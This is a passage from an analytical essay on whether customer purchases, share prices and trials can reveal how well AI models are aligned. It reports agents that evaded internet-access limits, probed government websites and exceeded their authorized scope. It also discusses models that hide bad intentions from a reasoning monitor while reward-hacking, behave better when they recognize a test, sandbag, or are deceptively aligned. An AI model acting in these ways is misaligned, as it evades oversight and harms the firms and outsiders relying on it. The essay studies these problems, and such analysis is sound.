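Growth from new models could also have hidden revenue lost because of the incidents. If the incidents had cost OpenAI 3% of its revenue while GPT-6 Astra raised it by 25%, revenue would still have grown by about 21%, and nobody outside the company could have separated the two effects. OpenAI also cut the prices of its cheaper models and said the cuts had increased usage.

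Long contracts might have delayed a response, but probably not by much. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic Has No Moat*, Lasn claims from his experience as a software developer that a customer can swap models in an afternoon. Large companies need longer, since Wang and colleagues found that their switching costs were rising. Even so, some of the penalty should have appeared by October if many customers had wanted to leave and had somewhere better to go.

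A firm could also have kept its supplier and restricted its agents. For example, it might let Claude propose changes to a customer database but require an employee to make them. This would be sensible when both leading suppliers had the same problem, and it would not appear in Ramp's data. The New Republic cites an Axios report that major American banks were detecting unauthorized AI agents inside customer accounts, so some firms are watching for them. That doesn't show that any of them changed supplier because of the July incidents.

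### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI twice interrupted its own work on its models. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training, evaluation and tool use more broadly for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the September pause to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access. Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

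OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests seem to have driven the decision, while the behavior of OpenAI's agents prompted the pauses. There is no sign that OpenAI was responding to lost customers.

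Regulators may have influenced the September decisions. Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and another incident would have brought more scrutiny. OpenAI may also have expected customers to object, since a bank is unlikely to want an agent that ignores its permissions. The prospect of losing customers can restrain a developer before anyone cancels, but the public record doesn't show how much OpenAI was worried about customers and how much about safety itself.

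The cost of these decisions is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated. If Astra accounted for the whole rise in annualized revenue from $40 billion to $50 billion, delaying a similar model by two weeks would cost about $385 million in sales, and each month's delay about $830 million. OpenAI gave up sales on this scale while it was trying to secure commitments from investors ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but another breach at that moment could have cost it far more.

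### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Before any of these incidents, Anthropic had weakened a commitment to restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The original version "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb points out that this requirement followed from the logic of the rules and that Anthropic never explicitly promised to pause. A critic quoted there says employees nevertheless described the policy as binding.

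Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, ended the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy firmly commits Anthropic to restraint only if it is in the lead. He also objected that the policy doesn't require a model to pass any check before release.

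The executive's explanation points to competition, though customers may never have asked Anthropic to be less careful. Customers tend to move to the most capable model, so a faster rival threatens the company's business. Buyers can therefore weaken a developer's safety commitments without knowing they exist.

Anthropic also defended the change on safety grounds, arguing that the world might become more dangerous if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. Askell and her co-authors described the same collective problem, and Anthropic has responded to it by making restraint conditional. In June it proposed a slowdown that it would join only if its leading competitors verifiably joined too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

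Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing costly choices, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these had cost Anthropic a great deal, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Some of these choices give up sales to protect outsiders, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders value than of what its customers will pay for.

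### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has long claimed that safety attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (December 2025) reported Amodei's view that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Its prospectus must describe the business and its risks, and investors can sue the company if the prospectus misleads them.

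Reuters reporters Wang and Soni reviewed a draft in September. In it, Anthropic called building "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems" a collective responsibility and predicted "the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni also reported that Anthropic considered the returns on its safety investments unclear. The draft did not disclose what the company spends on safety research. Anthropic had separately reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

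Both statements can be true. Customers may pay for a model that follows instructions and protects their data, while research into whether a future model would resist shutdown earns nothing. But a company with good evidence that customers reward safety work in general would be unlikely to call the returns unclear. The "will reward" statement is also a prediction, and it covers reliability and security as well as alignment.

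Anthropic was much more definite about how new models affect sales. It told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The New Republic reports that, in the public version, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Anthropic also warned in its S-1 that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any leading model could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

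This shared reputation weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose an incident costs the industry $10 billion in lost sales, spread evenly over five developers. The developer responsible loses only $2 billion, so it would lose money by spending $3 billion to prevent the incident, although the industry as a whole would gain $7 billion. For the incentive to be stronger, customers would have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

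Neither the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing nor the company's sales pitch is neutral evidence. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present its safety work as an advantage.

### The share sale

Anthropic sold shares at $83 on November 18, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, in the largest IPO in history.

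Investors were willing to buy shares in Anthropic even though it warned that its technology might cause human extinction. Reuters reported those warnings on September 28, and in early October prospective buyers still valued the company at up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month, and discussed even lower figures after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. The timing suggests that they worried more about money than about the warnings, though Anthropic had already been talking about catastrophic risk for years.

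A share price combines investors' expectations about everything that affects a company's profits. Suppose Anthropic's reputation for safety added 2% to its value, or $1.66 at the offer price. The shares fell by $14.33 from the opening to the close of their first day, almost nine times that amount. Demand also came from investors with no interest in safety. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and an analyst who thought some buyers were simply afraid of missing out.

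Investors also had no similar listed company to compare the company with. OpenAI is not yet listed, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also launches rockets. Public shareholders who want more or less caution can only sell their shares, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects most of the board.

The worst outcomes barely affect share prices, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, even if an accident costs everyone else far more. thezvi made a similar point that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if humanity went extinct. No investment would pay out in that case, so an investor who took the risk seriously would have no financial reason to prefer a safer developer's shares.

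Now that the shares trade daily, researchers could measure how their price moves after an unexpected safety incident, compared with other technology shares on the same day. This would be better evidence than the IPO price, particularly if OpenAI lists in 2027 and its shares can be used as a comparison. But even a clear movement would be hard to interpret. Breaking out of a test environment shows that an agent is both badly behaved and very capable, and the capability might raise the share price by more than the bad behavior lowers it.

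## Whether sales can test alignment research as they test capability research

Share prices and market shares combine everything a company does. Alignment researchers need to know something narrower, which is whether a particular method made models behave better. One argument holds that sales can tell them:

1. If people adopt a model because it does their work better, that is evidence that the capability research behind it succeeded.
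2. Customers also want models that follow their intentions and tell the truth.
3. So if people adopt a model because it does these things better, that is evidence that the alignment research behind it succeeded.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is mostly true, although people also like flattery. But the conclusion also requires that customers can tell whether a model does these things better. They can for some alignment properties. For example, someone who asks for a three-sentence summary notices at once if the model writes ten sentences.

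### Alignment methods that became products

The best evidence for the argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported results for InstructGPT, the models OpenAI produced by applying RLHF to GPT-3 to make it act on users' intentions.

OpenAI's raters compared answers to the kinds of prompts customers sent through its API. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

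Some of that lead came from prompts that didn't show GPT-3 what the user wanted. When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. On the Elo scale, its lead shrank from about 301 points to 156, so better prompting closed roughly half of it. The raters also weren't spending their own money. But InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in the instructions more reliably, and a paying customer can easily check that.

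Developers have marketed later methods similarly. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that didn't want a model to make up facts or do anything unpredictable. He presented constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, as one of the big ideas behind Claude. Anthropic later advertised that Claude 3 made fewer unnecessary refusals, and OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as more likely to abstain from answering.

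Some writers think developers have little choice but to align their models. *Automated AI R and D and AI Alignment* calls alignment a prerequisite for deploying any system. Fowler argues in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* that a model that ignores requests or regularly expresses toxic opinions is "ultimately bad for business". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that alignment can prevent misuse, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they call it "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models.

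Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's president, making a broader claim: "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". That is probably true, but it only describes what customers say they want, and they may still buy a less safe product if it is cheaper or writes better code.

### Who gets the credit for ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, was skeptical that this was a commercial success for alignment research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

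A commenter objected that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He gave more credit to the chat format, the ease of access and the public's failure to notice how much models had already improved.

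Other commenters looked for a comparison that would better isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained its earlier model text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and highly rated outputs. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT clearly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data, so the improvement may not be due to RLHF alone.

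Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer another comparison after it became aggressive with users in early 2023, but commenters had no clear evidence of how the market responded to its bad behavior. Relying on a guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, one commenter called it "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF mattered a great deal. In the discussion of Fowler's post, however, someone pointed out that people had found Sydney "cute / cool".

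Capability research has the same problem, because sales show only that the whole product is useful. ChatGPT's user numbers, for example, don't show how much of its appeal came from a larger model, better data or a new training method. Capability researchers usually answer such questions by training the same model with and without a method and comparing the results.

A developer could check the commercial value of an honesty method by running an A/B test between a model trained with the method and one trained without it. Such a test could have settled Christiano's disagreement with his critics. It would show which model customers preferred, but they might prefer a model that only seemed more honest.

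### Seeming honest

Suppose a developer thinks its new training method has a 50% chance of making a model honest and a 50% chance of only making it sound honest. If sales have a 60% chance of rising in the first case and a 50% chance in the second, a rise should increase the developer's confidence that the method makes the model honest only from 50% to about 55%. Now suppose a coding method also has a 50% chance of working, and sales have a 60% chance of rising if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A rise should then increase the developer's confidence in that method from 50% to about 86%.

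Training can improve appearances without fixing the behavior. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide those intentions but continued to reward-hack, or cheat to get a good score.

Other methods may do better. agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, describes an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a detector of signs of lying in its internal activity. The training cut lies from 25% to 5%. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined two models that give identical answers, one of them trained against such a detector. That model would get a better score from the detector without being any more honest. A customer would therefore need a separate count of lies, as in Cundy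 and Gleave's experiment, rather than the detector's score.

Customers can check many answers, such as invoice totals, so a model that hallucinates on these tasks will soon disappoint them, even if it sounds accurate. Checking also protects buyers from code that looks good but doesn't run.

Sales work less well as a test for omissions. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* noted that a researcher can usually verify a model's claim that a paper is missing an idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. A firm has the same difficulty with an agent that reports no problems, because an employee may have to repeat much of the work to check the report.

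### Failures most customers never see

Suppose an agent seriously exceeds its permissions in one of every million tasks. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of seeing this in a given year. It would need to run the agent for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the firm used a rival agent that fails ten times as often, it would have about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure in a year. More than 90% of the rival's customers of this size would therefore see none, and their own experience would give them no reason to switch to the safer agent. But if a new model raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 90%, the firm would get about 1,000 more successful tasks a year. Customers can judge capability from typical results, but some of the most important alignment failures are rare.

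Whether a rare failure is worth worrying about depends on its cost. If a firm's agent fails on average once every 100 years, the expected loss is $1 a year when a failure costs $100 and $100,000 a year when it costs $10 million. The larger loss would justify paying much more for a safer agent if the firm knew the failure rate.

The vendor is in a better position to find out. If it serves 10 billion tasks a year, about 10,000 of them will contain this failure, but it still has to recognize them. Suppose its monitoring software catches half of the failures and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. It will flag about 5,000 real failures and a million harmless tasks, so reviewers will have to examine roughly 200 tasks for each real failure they find. A vendor may prefer not to pay for that work if customers can't see the result.

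Rare failures can also be hard to detect in capability research. A model that does well on common programming languages may fail on an obscure one. But the few customers who need that language will encounter the problem often and can buy another model.

### Models that recognize a test

A company can also test an agent before buying it, but the agent may behave better during the trial than after the purchase. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes a trial less reliable if the model changes its behavior in response.

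Suppose agent A exceeds its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of test tasks and never exceeds its permissions in those. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, it will fail about twice. Agent B exceeds its permissions in 0.5% of real tasks but never recognizes a test, so it will fail about five times in the same trial. A buyer who compares the results will probably choose A, although A is four times as likely to exceed its permissions in real work.

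A trial can also mislead a buyer even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. agarriga discusses an experiment in which a simulated trading agent had an incentive to use inside information. Instructions that strongly discouraged misconduct reduced its rate to nearly 0%, while instructions that strongly encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100%. If the buyer writes careful instructions for the trial but employees later write careless ones, the trial will make the agent look safer than it is.

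Sales have an advantage over trials here because customers keep using the product for real work. If the firm in the earlier example bought agent A, the agent would fail about 200 times in 10,000 real tasks, and the firm could find those failures by checking the agent's records. Evaluation awareness is therefore a greater obstacle to choosing a model than to deciding whether to keep it, as long as someone checks the records.

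But a model might also behave well in ordinary use until it had enough power to do serious damage. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. No amount of customer satisfaction beforehand would rule it out, because a deceptive model would satisfy customers too.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. They also expect organizations to test systems on less important work before trusting them with more. An organization would shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked it to get them quickly, long before giving it control of a factory. This argument is a good reply to fears that an AI will crudely misunderstand its instructions, but it is weaker against deceptive alignment, since a deceptive model would pass the early tests.

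agarriga is more optimistic because models' written reasoning has mostly looked honest and hasn't shown them plotting to take over. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are some evidence against that optimism. In any case, agarriga's argument rests on experiments and observed behavior, so it could be right even if sales revealed nothing about alignment.

A model can hide its abilities by deliberately performing worse than it could, just as it can hide bad behavior. But hiding abilities would make it look less useful and so probably sell less, whereas hiding bad behavior can help it sell.

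### When other people bear the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model lacks the information to determine whether the customer will use the email for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). In either case, sales don't measure the email's effect on the recipient.

Sales can test a capability even when it harms outsiders. A model that writes better will also write better phishing emails, and if fraudsters pay for it because those emails work, their purchases are good evidence that it writes persuasively. The same purchases would also be evidence that its training in when to refuse had failed, but the vendor's accounts would record them only as sales to satisfied customers.

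### Whether commercial pressure will solve the problem

Even if sales are a poor test, companies might do the necessary research because unsafe products cost them money. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason businesses keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation where market forces are not enough.

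They support this with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and became the leader in safety outcomes, while its more aggressive rival Cruise was due to shut down in 2025 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these results, but they also say Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license, so the case partly shows what a regulator can do.

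Their counterexample is social media, where recommendation systems may have harmed users, but researchers still dispute how much, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations. By contrast, after a car crash, people can usually identify the vehicle and its maker. Customers may punish agents that delete their files as they punish unsafe cars, but flattery that slowly damages a friendship is more like the social media case.

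*Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026) also argues that money will do more for safety than altruism. It compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where expensive breaches created a market for firms such as CrowdStrike, and suggests that new laws could create similar demand by making unsafe AI expensive. The essay includes Kat Woods's opposing argument that customers usually care about improving their own lives immediately, so a profitable safety company may work quickly on the wrong problem. The cybersecurity comparison is most convincing where the buyer would suffer from the breach, and it gives less reason to expect a market for research that protects strangers.

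Carlsmith is hopeful about the related problem of evaluating research done by AI systems. He divides research by how people can judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they use experiments or mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or some planning for future AI systems, they mostly have to think and argue.

He puts much alignment research in the second group, and expects companies to work hard on evaluating it because the same problems interfere with profitable work. A company that wants AI to do biology research, for instance, can't have it cheat on experiments or flatter the scientists. Methods that prevent this should also help alignment researchers.

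Carlsmith doesn't find this fully reassuring. A company can try again if reward hacking ruins its attempt to build a more capable model, but it may not get another chance if reward hacking leaves a mistake in the case for releasing a dangerous one. Commercial work could also solve reward hacking too late, and it may not produce good ways to judge conceptual research.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that progress in capabilities can ultimately be checked against revenue, or even chip and electricity production, but that alignment depends on human judgments that may be wrong. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and thought it very possible that capability research was inherently easier to automate.

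In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues gave a more pessimistic account. They argued that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without attempting sabotage, because people have flawed judgment on some of the necessary tasks and won't notice systematic errors. They also explained that developers can't safely let a very advanced AI cause serious harm to see whether it would, so developers have to study substitutes such as honesty.

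At best, sales test those substitutes only in current models. Even if customers correctly judged that a model told the truth about invoices, they would learn little about whether a much more capable successor would accept being shut down. Capability researchers are also uncertain about future models, but they can release the successor and see whether it works. Christiano's case for RLHF is a partial answer to this problem. He thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder problems without first putting basic solutions into practice, though he didn't regard every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment.

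### Institutions that would make sales more informative

Incident reporting would help with rare failures by pooling the experience of many customers. If 1,000 firms each ran 10,000 tasks, an agent that failed once per million tasks would produce about 10 incidents, and an agent ten times worse would produce about 100. Buyers could easily tell the two agents apart, even though most of the firms would have seen no failures.

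The reports would need the same task counts that insurers need, a common definition of an incident, and a description of how people found each one. Otherwise, a vendor that searched its records carefully could lose customers to one that didn't.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, could examine evidence that buyers can't get. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing so much detail. A superintelligent Bob could invent it, so the detective would need to know more about Bob.

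Buyers are often in the detective's position. Embedded evaluators could study how the developer trained a model, inspect the model's internal activity and sample records of real use, where the model has no artificial test to recognize. As with the state audits, buyers would benefit only if the evaluators published comparable results, including unfavorable ones.

Liability would give vendors a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, but only if victims could trace the harm to the vendor responsible. Suppose a vendor's products fail 10,000 times a year, each failure costs outsiders $50,000, and the vendor could halve the failures by spending $100 million a year. That would prevent $250 million of the $500 million in annual harm. If victims could trace and win compensation for only 5% of the failures, the vendor would save just $12.5 million in damages, far less than it spent. If better incident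 records let victims win compensation for half of the failures, the vendor would save $125 million, more than the safety work cost.
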